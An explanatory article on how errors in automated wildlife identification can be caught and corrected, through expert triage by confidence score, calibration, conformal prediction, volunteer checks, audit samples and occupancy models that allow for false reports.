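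Rare species can have so few true records that a handful of errors would outnumber them. Vernasco (2026), in *Passive acoustic monitoring reveals the limited distribution of an indicator species*, used recorders and BirdNET to look for the white-headed woodpecker at 227 random points in two national forests in the northern Blue Mountains of the United States. The recorders ran for an average of just over four weeks at each point. People reviewed BirdNET's woodpecker predictions before the analysis, and 7.5% of the points, about 17, had the bird.

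If unreviewed false reports from BirdNET had occurred in just 2% of the weeks at the other 210 points, they would have added about 18 falsely occupied points and doubled the woodpecker's apparent range. They would also have made it much harder to see the study's other finding, that the bird avoids areas with a lot of lodgepole pine. Reviewing the predictions for one species was manageable, and it protected both results.

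A first record for a country, an extension of a species' known range or the rediscovery of a lost animal may rest on one photograph. An analysis of many sites can hold up despite some errors, but a claim based on one photograph has no support if the animal was misidentified. When the general-purpose model identified a Colombian marsupial as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, it in effect extended that species' known range from Panama into South America.

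Searching a dataset for surprising records selects for errors. Suppose a database holds a million records, of which 99.9% are right. The 1,000 errors would hardly affect a map of a common bird. But suppose 100 of them place a species outside its known range, and the database also contains ten genuine range extensions. A search for out-of-range records will find 110, of which only about 9% are real. The database's overall accuracy is therefore almost no help in judging whether a particular surprising record is right.

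Experts can check such claims quickly because there are so few of them. The developers of DeepForestVision, a classifier for African rainforest animals, also recommend that software do most of the work while people validate rare or high-stakes records (*Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests*, The Applied Ecologist, 2026). For a first record, experts also have to rule out a doctored image.

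Automated identification can also hide a discovery, because a classifier may give an animal that is not on its species list the name of a look-alike. Paez Salamanca points out that this matters most in surveys that aim to find out which species live at a site.

Some of the safeguards against false records make this worse. SpeciesNet's country rule and the Gothenburg team's list of local birds remove many implausible identifications, but they also prevent the software from correctly naming a newly arrived species. The software may then record it as a familiar local species, and a reviewer who checks only surprising records will never see it.

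## How can the hard cases be sent to experts?

If a project can check only one record in ten, that tenth should contain as many of the errors as possible. Triage means choosing which records to accept automatically and which to send to an expert. The simplest form uses only the classifier's confidence score. The project chooses a threshold, accepts every record that scores at or above it and sends the rest to experts.

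### Where to put the threshold

Suppose experts check 1,000 records to see how the scores behave, and find that the classifier named 900 of them correctly. If the project has *N* records and accepts *A* of them, and *E* of the accepted ones are wrong, then coverage is *A*/*N* and the error rate among accepted records is *E*/*A*. Lowering the threshold might change these as follows:

| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Error rate among accepted | Sent to experts |
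|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 500 |
| 0.85 | 700 | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | 300 |
| 0.70 | 850 | 85% | 35 | 4.1% | 150 |
| 0.50 | 950 | 95% | 70 | 7.4% | 50 |
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |

A graph of the error rate against coverage shows the result of each threshold the project could choose. If experts correct all the referred records, the error rate of the finished dataset is coverage multiplied by the error rate among accepted records, which is 1.5% at a threshold of 0.85.

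The changes from one row to the next matter more than the figures in any single row. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 removes 200 expert checks and lets in ten more errors. Lowering it from 0.70 to 0.50 removes only 100 checks and lets in 35 more errors. More than a third of those newly accepted records are wrong, although the error rate for all accepted records is still 7.4%.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare curves like this one with an ideal curve, where every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is *a*, the ideal error rate is zero up to a coverage of *a*, and 1 − *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. Here the ideal classifier could accept up to 900 records without a mistake.

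Even with a perfect ranking, triage can do less as a project grows. If experts can check *H* of *N* records, coverage has to be at least 1 − *H*/*N*. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time and experts can check 50,000 records a year. With a million records, coverage must be at least 95%, and a perfect ranking would leave no errors among the accepted records. With ten million, coverage must be at least 99.5%, and at least 4.5% of the accepted records will be wrong however well the scores rank them. Lowering that minimum would take a more accurate classifier or more experts.

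Many projects set their thresholds by trial and error. The staff of The Quoin, a 7,000-hectare property in Tasmania, call this "something of an art" in *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys*. Their classifier labelled brown rocks as wallabies when the threshold was too low and missed real animals when it was too high. It also gives higher confidence scores to wombats and Tasmanian devils than to bandicoots, so a single threshold would send bandicoots to experts more often.

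### Calibration

The simplest way to calibrate a neural network's scores is temperature scaling. The network produces a number *z* for each species. The score for species *k* is exp(*z*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all species, so the scores add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every *z* by the same number *T* before this step. If there are only two species, with *z* values of 4 and 1, the first scores 95% without scaling and 80% with *T* = 2.12. Developers choose the *T* that makes the scores best fit the outcomes on a set of expert-checked records kept out of training. Scaling doesn't change the order of the species within a record, so the classifier's first choice stays the same.

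A single *T* cannot help much if the classifier is overconfident about bitterns and underconfident about robins. For BirdNET, *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* therefore recommends either reviewing detections down to a chosen threshold or converting the scores to probabilities one species at a time. To convert them, an expert listens to clips that BirdNET labelled as one species, across a range of scores, and marks each label right or wrong. Software then fits a logistic curve that gives a detection with score *s* a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* + *bs*))) of being right. The score threshold for a probability *p* is (ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − *a*)/*b*.

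If the checks give *a* = −4 and *b* = 8 for a species, a detection with a score of about 0.77 has a 90% chance of being right. If they give *a* = −6 and *b* = 7 for another species, even a detection with a score of 1 has only a 73% chance, so somebody has to listen to every detection.

The BirdNET team supplies a function that does this calculation from a table of checked detections and either a target probability or a target precision. With a target probability of 90%, the lowest-scoring accepted clip has a 90% chance of being correctly identified. A target precision of 90% gives a lower threshold, because accepted clips only have to be right 90% of the time on average, and the lowest-scoring ones can be much less reliable.

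*A post‐processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition* found that species-specific thresholds set this way produced a mix of species similar to the one observers recorded at the same places in north-eastern Vermont. *Enhancing an Avian Sound Recognition Model's Detection Precision via Logistic Regression* describes a protocol, demonstrated on the European robin, that also fits a separate threshold for each location where necessary.

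### What calibration adds

Rabanser and Papernot show that calibration alone does not improve triage much. If calibration changes the scores but not the order of the records, the project can accept exactly the same records by moving the threshold on the raw scores. In the two-species example, accepting calibrated scores above 0.934 is the same as accepting raw scores above 0.996. With more than two species, temperature scaling can reorder some records, but in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on everyday images it improved calibration and barely changed the error–coverage curve. Averaging the answers of five separately trained networks improved the curve most, because it changed which records ranked highest.

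Calibrated scores still help a project estimate its errors before anybody checks the records. If 1,000 accepted records have an average calibrated score of 0.98, the project can expect about 20 errors. Calibrating each species separately also changes which records go to experts. Suppose a raw score of 0.6 means a 95% chance of being right for a robin, and 0.8 means a 60% chance for a bittern. A shared threshold of 0.7 on the raw scores would accept the bittern and refer the robin, although the robin identification is more likely to be right.

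These benefits depend on calibrating with suitable records. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) tested four classifiers on eight collections of expert-labelled recordings. It left out BirdNET because BirdNET's training data overlapped with the test recordings. For Perch v2, the average gap between the score and the true frequency of the species was 1.4 percentage points in one collection and 22.5 in another. This classifier was consistently underconfident, which would send experts clips they did not need to hear. Two others were mostly overconfident, which is worse because misidentified clips can skip expert review. One of those two, AudioProtoPNet, was still the best of the four at ranking clips that contained a species above clips that did not, so a classifier can rank clips well and be poorly calibrated.

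Correcting the scores with settings from a different collection sometimes made them worse. At one site, it increased AudioProtoPNet's average underconfidence from about one point to 12. Fitting two settings per species to the first ten minutes of each collection worked much better, improving the scores for nearly every combination of classifier and collection. But ten minutes will often contain no call from a rare species, so the correction for that species would be based entirely on clips without it. Schwinger and colleagues warn that a threshold tuned on common species may not suit rare ones.

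### Triage on 7,090 diatoms

N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, tested the whole procedure on diatoms, single-celled algae that biologists use to judge the condition of rivers and lakes. The standard methods require species names, and the number of specialists who can supply them is falling. Diatoms are also hard to identify because their size and shape change over the life cycle and pollution can deform them. Specialists can disagree about the same specimen.

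The images came from French regional atlases. After dropping taxa with a single image, N'gadi and colleagues had 35,447 images of 759 taxa. They used 25,522 to train a small standard network, 2,835 to calibrate it and choose a threshold, and 7,090 to test it.

The network identified 95% of the test images correctly. N'gadi and colleagues relied mainly on a stricter measure, the macro-averaged F1. The F1 score of a taxon combines its precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For example, the bittern classifier with 75% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 82%. Macro-averaging takes the plain average over all taxa, so a taxon with three images counts as much as one with 300. The network's macro-averaged F1 was 90.35%.

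Its raw scores were overconfident. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores, was 0.117. Temperature scaling with *T* = 2.12 cut it to 0.055, but an average gap of 5.5 percentage points is still too wide to read a score of 0.934 as a 93.4% chance of being right.

The chosen threshold accepted 66.2% of the test images, with a macro-averaged F1 of 99.01% among them. The other 33.8% would go to an expert. They included every test image of several taxa that made up less than 0.3% of the training images, and many small specimens or cells lying on their side, which specialists also find difficult.

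The result is good, but 99.01% does not mean an error rate of 0.99%, and the figure presumably covers only taxa that had accepted images to score. The test images also came from the same atlases as the training images, so the network was not tested on images from a new microscope or an unfamiliar river. N'gadi and colleagues point out that "rare" here means rare in the atlases. *Achnanthidium minutissimum*, for example, always went to experts, although it is very common in fresh water. In a river sample full of it, the experts' share could be far more than a third.

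Even at the tested rate, experts would have to check 338,000 of a million specimens. At one minute each, that is about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Most of that time would be spent confirming correct names. If the network is right on 95% of all specimens, it misnames 50,000 of the million. If 1% of the accepted specimens are wrong, about 43,000 of those errors are among the 338,000 referred, so the network would have correctly named about six of every seven specimens the experts checked. The macro-averaged target explains some of the high referral rate, because a single mistake in a small taxon lowers the average a lot.

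### Broader names

One way to shorten the queue for experts is to accept a doubtful record under a genus or family name, as SpeciesNet does. The broader name is often reliable even when the species is uncertain. *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data* (Sharpe, Hill and colleagues, 2025) reports that a British classifier's precision exceeded 95% only for "bird", a category into which the researchers had merged all bird species.

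The amount of information lost depends on which species the classifier confuses. Ocelot and margay share a genus, so a genus-level label still identifies a small cat. Impala and common duiker share only a family, which also includes buffalo. Aardvark and giant pangolin, which the African classifier confused, are related only as placental mammals. A count of deer can use "deer family", but a diatom survey that needs species names cannot use a genus, so its uncertain records still have to go to an expert.

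### A list of candidates

Conformal prediction gives the expert a short list of species instead of a single name, with a stated chance that the right species is on it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) applies it to plant and wildlife photographs. Suppose a project wants the list to include the right species 90% of the time and has 99 expert-checked photographs that the classifier did not train on. The project takes the score the classifier gave the correct species in each photograph, sorts these scores from high to low, and uses the 90th as its cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.07, the list for a new photograph contains every species that scores at least 0.07. The spotted cat with scores of 0.45 for ocelot and 0.40 for margay would reach the expert as "ocelot or margay" if no other species scored at least 0.07.

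If the new photograph is ranked with the 99 checked ones by the score the classifier gave each photograph's correct species, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case its correct species is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, although an inaccurate classifier will produce long lists.

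The argument works only if the new photograph is as likely as the others to hold any place in the ranking. This condition, called exchangeability, is met if the checked photographs are a random sample of the collection, but not if they come from other locations. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses camera-trap pictures as a test case because new cameras bring different lighting, angles and backgrounds.

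Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all records. If rare species make up 5% of the photographs and their lists never include the right name, while the lists for common species include it 95% of the time, the overall figure is just over 90%. Setting a separate cutoff for each species would address this, but this requires at least nine checked photographs per species for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. A species with fewer has to go on every list. In the diatom study, the 2,835 calibration images could have provided nine each for at most 315 taxa, so at least 444 others would have been on every list.

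Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. One divides each species' score by that species' share of the training images before applying a shared cutoff, which puts more rare species on the lists. The other sets each species' cutoff between the shared one and the one calculated for that species alone. The second method weakens the formal guarantee from 90% to 80%, but in their tests the lists included the correct species close to 90% of the time.

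The guarantee does not cover the practice of accepting every record whose list has one name and referring the others to experts. Of 1,000 photographs, 100 may have lists without the correct species. If 800 lists contain a single name and all 100 failures are among them, 12.5% of the accepted records are wrong.

### Place, season and recorder

Software can also weigh a record's date, location, rarity and habitat, as Butterfly Conservation's moth verifiers do when there is no photo. Calibrated scores make the calculation simple. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 60% chance of being one moth and 40% of being its look-alike, and assumes the two are equally common. The odds are 3 to 2 in favour of the first. If recorders find the look-alike nine times as often in that county and month, the odds become 3 to 18, and the first moth's chance drops to about 14%.

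According to a Biological Records Centre workshop report, a few recording schemes accept records as "considered correct" without a human decision if they pass iRecord's automatic checks, and BirdTrack, a British bird-recording scheme, also accepts records that pass all its checks.

This goes further than what verifiers generally told Lowe and colleagues they would support, which was flagging and ranking with people overseeing the decisions. The discussions also identified opportunities for tools that explain their suggestions and give clearer feedback to both recorders and verifiers. Lowe and colleagues propose a pipeline that would use a large language model for the feedback, as an addition to the present rule checks. The verifiers' wish for oversight does not rule out automatic acceptance, since many of them already accept records in batches. A scheme could reasonably count a written rule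 as oversight if its experts have approved it and can inspect it.

Setting such rules requires knowing how the classifier performs on each species. Skinner and Hutchinson describe a test of the Naturalis classifier on more than 6.2 million images from accepted records, covering almost 18,000 species in 75 groups. Accepted records are probably easier to identify than the rest, so a threshold based on this test may be too lenient for records still waiting to be checked.

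Context checks also make some real discoveries look like errors. If the checks only send unusual records to an expert, these discoveries are delayed. If they lower the score of every record outside a species' known range and the project discards low-scoring records, maps will keep showing the old range after the species has moved.

### Volunteers and machines

Volunteers can check doubtful records before experts see them. *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications* (Huebner, Palmer and Packer, 2024) describes a test of this approach with an early classifier in the Snapshot Safari camera projects in Africa. Volunteers named the animal in every picture, and the number needed depended on the classifier's answer. For example, if the classifier labelled a picture as wildebeest with 80% confidence, five confirmations were enough to accept the label. For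 most species, a label needed half of ten votes or a quarter of 15. The research team reviewed the pictures that volunteers could not settle. Adding the classifier halved the time the volunteers needed.

The researchers compared the results with expert labels for 5,314 sets of pictures. The classifier alone was wrong on 34.89%, and the combination on 8.73%. The researchers chose to include every available record of rare species, so both error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary pictures. In the developers' own test, on a more typical mix, the classifier gave 69.5% of records a score of at least 95%, and it was right on 97.2% of those.

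Volunteers helped most with distinctive animals that were rare in the classifier's training data. The classifier had trained on four pictures of caracals, a kind of cat, and misidentified 83% of caracals, mostly as lions. Volunteers cut that error rate to 3%. But they raised the error rate for two of the 44 types of animal. For Thomson's gazelle it rose from 7.2% to 9.5%, and for aardwolves from 37% to 45%. Volunteers mistook many aardwolves for striped hyenas, perhaps because they hoped to see a hyena. A project that sends doubtful records to volunteers therefore needs to know which look-alikes they confuse, and Huebner and colleagues advise researchers to review those species themselves.

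Sharpe and colleagues, who were led from Durham University, compared three sources of labels for 4,849 picture sequences from MammalWeb. The most common answer among registered volunteers was right for 97% of sequences and the classifier for 78%. Anonymous visitors, who used touch screens at a museum in Newcastle during a dinosaur exhibition, managed 71%. The team then accepted a label only when people and the classifier agreed:

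| Who had to agree with the classifier | Sequences with agreement | Share of all sequences | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First registered volunteer | 3,676 | 76% | 96% |
| Most registered volunteers | 3,321 | 68% | 97% |
| Most museum visitors | 1,713 | 35% | 98% |

The museum visitors' result is the most surprising. Visitors and the classifier were both mediocre on their own, but when they agreed they were right 98% of the time, because they seldom make the same mistake. However, nearly two-thirds of the sequences still needed someone else to identify them.

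The classifier added much less to a good volunteer's accuracy. The first registered volunteer was right on 95% of all sequences, and on 96% of those where the classifier agreed. When the two disagreed, the volunteer was still right roughly nine times in ten. The benefit is that volunteers spend less time, since one volunteer and a classifier can settle three-quarters of the sequences, whereas the consensus of registered volunteers used between six and seven people on average.

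None of the combinations reached 95% precision for "nothing", meaning a sequence without an animal. People tend to choose this label when they see only a blurred or partial animal. This is a weakness for triage because most projects never look again at pictures marked as empty.

### Confident errors and the audit sample

All of these methods depend on a sign of doubt, such as a low score, an unlikely date or a disagreement. When the classifier is confidently wrong and the record looks plausible, the record is accepted without an expert seeing it. Rabanser and Papernot found that this problem gets worse as new data become less like the training data. The more they distorted the test images, the further the results fell below the ideal curve. The results also fell further below it on cancer images from a hospital that the classifier had not trained on.

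Raising the confidence threshold may not help, as the many false BirdNET detections above 0.85 in Gothenburg showed. In images from the Quoin's cameras, software repeatedly labelled a tuft of grass as an echidna and a burnt stick as a forest raven. Staff there now delete such boxes in their own reviewing software, but someone had to notice the errors first. Some confident errors are easy to spot, such as the grizzly bears that software reported in parts of Washington state where nobody has seen one for decades, but a reviewer would have no obvious reason to question a roe deer labelled as a fallow deer in an English wood.

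Checking the referred diatoms cannot show how many of the 662,000 accepted ones were confidently misidentified, so the project also needs an audit sample that includes accepted diatoms.

N'gadi and colleagues define the goal as keeping the chance that the true error rate exceeds a target below some small level. They chose their threshold by a simpler method that does not guarantee this, but a project could test the threshold with an audit sample. If the true error rate among accepted records is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So if an expert checks 299 random accepted records and finds no errors, the project can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A sample with one error must include 473 records to support the same claim, and a sample with two errors must include 628.

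The project has to choose the sample size in advance. If it plans a sample of 299, finds an error and then extends the sample until the result looks good, the risk of a false assurance rises above 5%.

Planning to check only 299 records is also optimistic. Even if the true error rate is 0.5%, comfortably within the target, a sample of that size will contain at least one error, and so fail the test, about 78% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the project needs to check nearly 2,000 records and allow up to 12 errors. That is still far fewer than the 338,000 specimens that triage would refer.

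The required number hardly changes with the size of the dataset, so 299 checks are about as informative for six million accepted records as for 662,000. An audit sample drawn from all records must be larger, because only the accepted ones count towards the 299. At 66.2% coverage, about 452 records would yield 299 accepted ones, and the other 153 would have gone to an expert anyway.

The records must also come from separate events, not ten frames of the same deer. An expert who misnames 1% of specimens at random would report about three errors in 299 even if the classifier had made none. A second expert should therefore look at every apparent error, ideally without seeing the name given by the classifier or the first expert.

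Showing an error rate below 1% for each of the 759 diatom taxa separately would take at least 299 checks per taxon, or 226,941 in total. That is about two-thirds of the number of referrals, and many taxa would have fewer than 299 accepted specimens to check. Most projects can do this only for a few species that matter to them.

The Quoin's staff doubt that it is worth reviewing a thousand images to correct 20 from pademelon, a small wallaby-like animal, to wallaby. But they also hope to find the eastern bettong, a small marsupial that now lives only in eastern Tasmania and that they have not yet confirmed on the property. A random sample of 299 records would almost certainly miss a bettong that the classifier confidently called a pademelon. One of their cameras recorded 128 pademelon sequences in the latest survey, and a person could look through all of them in an afternoon.

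## Can statistics correct for identifications nobody has checked?

If experts audit a random sample of identifications and find that a classifier reports a species too often, an analyst can subtract the excess from the total for the whole collection, including the records that no expert has seen. This can correct a total or an average, but it cannot show whether any particular unchecked record is right.

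### Correcting a total

Suppose a classifier reports a species in 12% of 100,000 images, and an expert checks a random sample of 1,000. The classifier reported the species falsely in 4% of the checked images and missed it in 1%. It therefore overstates the species' share by three percentage points, and the corrected share is 9%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out corrections of this kind for averages, medians, regression coefficients and other statistics. For an average, *c* is the classifier's answer on an image (1 if it reports the species, 0 if not) and *x* is the expert's answer. The estimate is the average of *c* over all the images plus the average of *x* − *c* over the checked ones. Here that is 12% + (1% − 4%) = 9%.

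With *n* checked images out of *N*, the standard error is √(variance of (*x* − *c*)/*n* + variance of *c*/*N*). In the example this is √(0.049/1,000 + 0.106/100,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. An expert who ignored the classifier and counted the species in the 1,000 images would also get about 9%, but with a standard error of 0.9 points, and would have to check about 1,630 images to match the smaller error. The classifier helps because it disagrees with the expert on only 5% of images, so the average disagreement varies less from sample to sample than the share of images with the species.

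The uncorrected figure looks far more precise than either. With 100,000 images, its 95% confidence interval runs from 11.8% to 12.2%, well above 9%. In all the applications Angelopoulos and colleagues tried, intervals calculated from the predictions alone also missed the true value.

One of their examples used galaxy pictures labelled by volunteers for the Galaxy Zoo 2 project. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, the researchers needed 189 labelled galaxies when they corrected a classifier's predictions and 449 when they used human labels alone. In another example, they tested whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in the parts that have no fixed structure. Combining experimental labels with predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, cut the number of labels needed from 799 to 316. The reduction was smaller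 for gene activity in yeast, from 900 labels to 764.

### When the classifier makes the estimate worse

The correction can also make the interval wider than it would be using the expert's answers alone. If a species appears in 0.1% of images, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate reports it in about 1.1%. The differences between the expert and the classifier then vary more than the expert's answers do. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the classifier a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, calculated from the data. The estimate is λ times the average of *c* over all images, plus the average of *x* − λ*c* over the checked ones. When λ is 0, the classifier has no effect, and when λ is 1, the result is the original correction.

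| | Common species | Rare species |
|---|---|---|
| True share of images | 9% | 0.1% |
| Share the classifier reports | 12% | 1.1% |
| Standard error, 1,000 checked images alone | 0.90 points | 0.10 points |
| Standard error, original correction | 0.71 points | 0.32 points |
| Standard error, weighted correction | 0.61 points | 0.10 points |

For the common species, the best weight is about 0.65, and without the classifier the expert would have to check about 2,200 images to get an equally precise estimate. For the rare species, the weight is about 0.08, so the classifier has little effect on the estimate. This keeps the classifier from harming the estimate, but the result is still of little use because its standard error is as large as the share itself. A random sample of 1,000 images will contain about one picture of the species, which is too few for any formula to estimate the share precisely.

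Later methods try to get more precise estimates from the same checks. Kher, Oikonomou and Zampetakis (2025), in *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference*, report narrower confidence intervals than existing methods gave on data from ecology, astronomy, the census and other sources.

### Occupancy models that expect false reports

Averages over images are easier to correct than the share of sites where a species lives, which many ecologists want to estimate. An ordinary occupancy model can badly overestimate that share, as with the rabbits in Doñana, because it assumes that every report of the species is correct.

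Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, dropped that assumption. Let *ψ* be the share of occupied sites, *p* the chance that a visit to an occupied site produces a report, and *f* the chance of a false report on a visit to an empty site. The probability of a particular series of *n* visits with *k* reports is then

*ψp*^*k*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) + (1 − *ψ*)*f*^*k*(1 − *f*)^(*n* − *k*).

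The first part covers the possibility that the species lives at the site, and the second covers the possibility that it does not and all *k* reports are false. Setting *f* to zero gives the ordinary model.

In Royle and Link's simulations, the species lived at 60% of 500 sites, each visited five times. With a 60% chance of detection and false reports on 5% of visits, the ordinary model's estimates of occupancy averaged 70%, and the new model's averaged 60%. The new model was less reliable in smaller, noisier surveys. With 100 sites, a 40% chance of detection and false reports on 10% of visits, its estimates averaged 56%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

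The formula also fits the same data equally well with two different occupancy rates. If 80% of sites are occupied, and visits produce a report 70% of the time at occupied sites and 40% of the time at empty ones, the data will look the same as if 20% of sites were occupied, with reports on 40% of visits to occupied sites and 70% of visits to empty ones. Collecting more data of the same kind can never settle which is right. Royle and Link resolve this by assuming that reports are more frequent at occupied sites. That is reasonable for most classifiers but would fail if, say, a noisy look-alike lived mainly where the target species did not.

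Applying the model to a month of bird counts at 50 roadside stops, each visited 11 times, lowered estimated occupancy from 84% to 43% for the ovenbird, a North American warbler, and from 72% to 36% for the common yellowthroat. The model estimated that observers mistakenly reported yellowthroats on 10% of visits to stops without them. Nobody knew the true figures. The model has no information to distinguish a stop where observers occasionally hear a distant ovenbird from an empty stop where they occasionally report one by mistake, so it may have treated some real ovenbirds as mistakes.

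### Why a few certain records help so much

Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, added the missing information by dividing the reports into certain and uncertain ones. An occupied site can produce both kinds, but an empty site can produce only uncertain reports. The model estimates the chance, *b*, that a genuine detection counts as certain.

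| | No report | Uncertain report | Certain report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty site | 1 − *f* | *f* | 0 |
| Occupied site | 1 − *p* | (1 − *b*)*p* | *bp* |

A certain report cannot come from an empty site, so a single one proves that a site is occupied. The model can use such sites to estimate how often the species produces a report where it lives. The swapped solution, which treats the empty sites as occupied and the occupied sites as empty, no longer fits the data. In an automated survey, the certain reports could be clips or pictures that an expert has confirmed.

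Miller and colleagues tested the idea with recorded frog calls played through loudspeakers, so they knew which sites were "occupied". The ordinary model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. A model in which a small part of the true detections were labelled as certain gave estimates very close to the truth. In their simulations, this model also did better than an ordinary model fitted to only the certain reports, so even doubtful reports carry some information.

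Researchers applied a model that allows for mistaken identifications to wild frogs at 124 sites in and around a national historical park along the Potomac. Surveyors listened for calls at every site and searched ponds near some of them, where they could identify frogs in the hand. For the pickerel frog, allowing for mistakes cut the estimated share of sites occupied by more than half, although the estimated false-report rate was only 2.7% per visit. Yet by the usual statistical measure, this model fit the data only slightly better than one that ignored mistakes. Two models that fit a survey almost equally well can give very different estimates of how widespread a frog is, and the choice between them then depends mostly on what the surveyors know about how often people mishear frogs.

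False-positive models can also fail in practice. In *Mislabeled and Misunderstood*, a survey of large mammals in India's Deccan Peninsula, they ran into computing errors and gave unreliable estimates. The researchers went back to the ordinary model, counting only the certain detections and treating the uncertain ones as non-detections. This is a sensible fallback, though it wastes data and leaves fewer detections of scarce species.

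### Using the scores themselves

All these models start with a yes or no for each visit, so somebody has to choose a confidence threshold. Score-based models use the raw scores instead. They assume that the scores of clips with the species form one bell curve and the scores of clips without it form another, centered on a lower score. A score is stronger evidence that the species is present or absent when it is much more likely under one curve than the other.

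For example, one classifier's scores for clips with howler monkey howls averaged 2.6 (standard deviation 2.3) on the transformed scale that the model uses, and its scores for clips without howls averaged −2.2 (standard deviation 1.1). A score of 0 is about twice as likely for a clip with a howl as for one without, so it is weak evidence of a monkey. A score of 2 is nearly 700 times as likely for a clip with a howl. If only one clip in 10,000 contains a howl, however, a clip that scores 2 has only about a 6% chance of containing one, so the model also has to estimate how often the animals call.

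*A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* takes this furthest by using BirdNET scores with no checked records. In its simulations, the model converged in 70% to 90% of runs. In those runs, its 95% intervals contained the true occupancy more than 80% of the time in three of the four scenarios, but only 45% of the time in the fourth, where the scores of true and false reports overlapped least and false reports were rarest. With so few false reports, the model had little data on what their scores look like.

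The same study fitted the model to recordings of five farmland birds at 49 sites in Saxony, Germany. The model fitted the recordings better than simpler models did, but was not clearly better at predicting where human observers had found the birds. One problem was that many common whitethroat scores lay close to the maximum, so they did not form a bell curve. Another was that BirdNET's tree sparrow scores rose together with its scores for the similar-sounding house sparrow. A house sparrow can produce a high tree sparrow score, and a model that treats high scores as good evidence cannot detect the error.

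### Howler monkeys in Belize

Researchers rarely run several of these methods on one survey. *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) does so with recordings of the Yucatán black howler monkey from 58 points in Belize. The recorders were there to detect hunters' gunshots, but howls also triggered them because they have a similar abrupt start. The team trained a classifier to find the howls.

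To establish a reference, the researchers reviewed more than 4,000 four-second clips, some chosen at random or by schedule and others because they scored highly. They confirmed monkeys at 32 of the 58 sites, or 55%. They then tried each method on a survey of 28 dawns per site, usually with far fewer checked clips or none.

| Method | Clips checked | Estimated occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, highest-scoring clip on every third day | 580 | 57% |
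| Ordinary model, all clips above a score of 0.77 on every third day | 759 | 54% |
| Ordinary model, random clips | 580 | 26% |
| Royle and Link's model | None | 56% |
| Miller's model, checks as a second survey method | 580 | 58% |
| Miller's model, certain and uncertain reports | 580 | 68% |
| Model of the number of reports per day | None | 30% |
| Score-based model | None | 72% |
| Same score-based model, highest-scoring clips checked | 580 | 53% |
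| A different score-based model | None | 91% |

The simplest approach did as well as any. An expert listened to the ten clips from each site that the classifier rated highest, and an ordinary model handled the rest. This works because people rarely mistake a howler monkey for anything else, so checking removes the false reports, and ten such clips are usually enough to find an animal that howls loudly nearly every day. Checking random clips did badly, confirming the monkey at only five sites, because so few of them contained a howl.

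Royle and Link's model, with no checked clips in the survey data, came within one percentage point of the reference, but its accuracy depended on the threshold. At thresholds above 0.25 its estimates stayed within 14 points of the reference, while at lower thresholds the error reached 45 points. Most surveys have no reference, so researchers would not know how far off their estimates were.

How the team chose clips to check mattered even more for Miller's model with certain and uncertain reports. At a threshold of 0.01, the model estimated occupancy at 97% when the team checked the highest-scoring clips and 16% when it checked random ones. Katsis and colleagues suggest that checking only promising clips distorts the model's estimate of how often reports are false. The extremely low threshold made this worse, and the model's estimates were much steadier at higher thresholds. The two most complex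 models also failed to converge when the team added checked clips, though the added clips should have helped.

The comparison probably favours listening to high-scoring clips, because the reference relied heavily on them. If monkeys at some sites called only faintly, both the listening and the reference would miss them. The howler monkey is also an easy case, because its call is loud and distinctive and the classifier separates it well from other sounds. For a quiet bird with a common look-alike, ten clips per site might all be false positives, and a false-positive model could then be worth the extra work.

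### The time of day

False reports can also change an animal's apparent behaviour. BirdNET often mistakes boreal owls for Wilson's snipe, which creates false night-time records of snipe. An ecologist studying when snipe are active could publish a pattern partly produced by owl calls.

Meliane, Rita and colleagues (2026), in *Nocturnal at Noon?*, correct for false identifications by modelling the records as a mixture of two daily patterns, one for true records and one for false ones. The model divides the day into 24 hours. If *θ* is the share of records that are right, the share of all records that fall in a given hour is *θ* times the share of true records that fall in that hour, plus (1 − *θ*) times the share of false records that do. An expert checks a random subset of the records to estimate how large *θ* is and when the errors happen.

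Suppose 70% of the records are correct, and 1% of the correct records but 20% of the wrong ones fall between midnight and one o'clock. That hour then holds 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7% of all records, and only about a tenth of those are correct. The model shrinks the midnight peak accordingly, even though it cannot identify which midnight records are correct.

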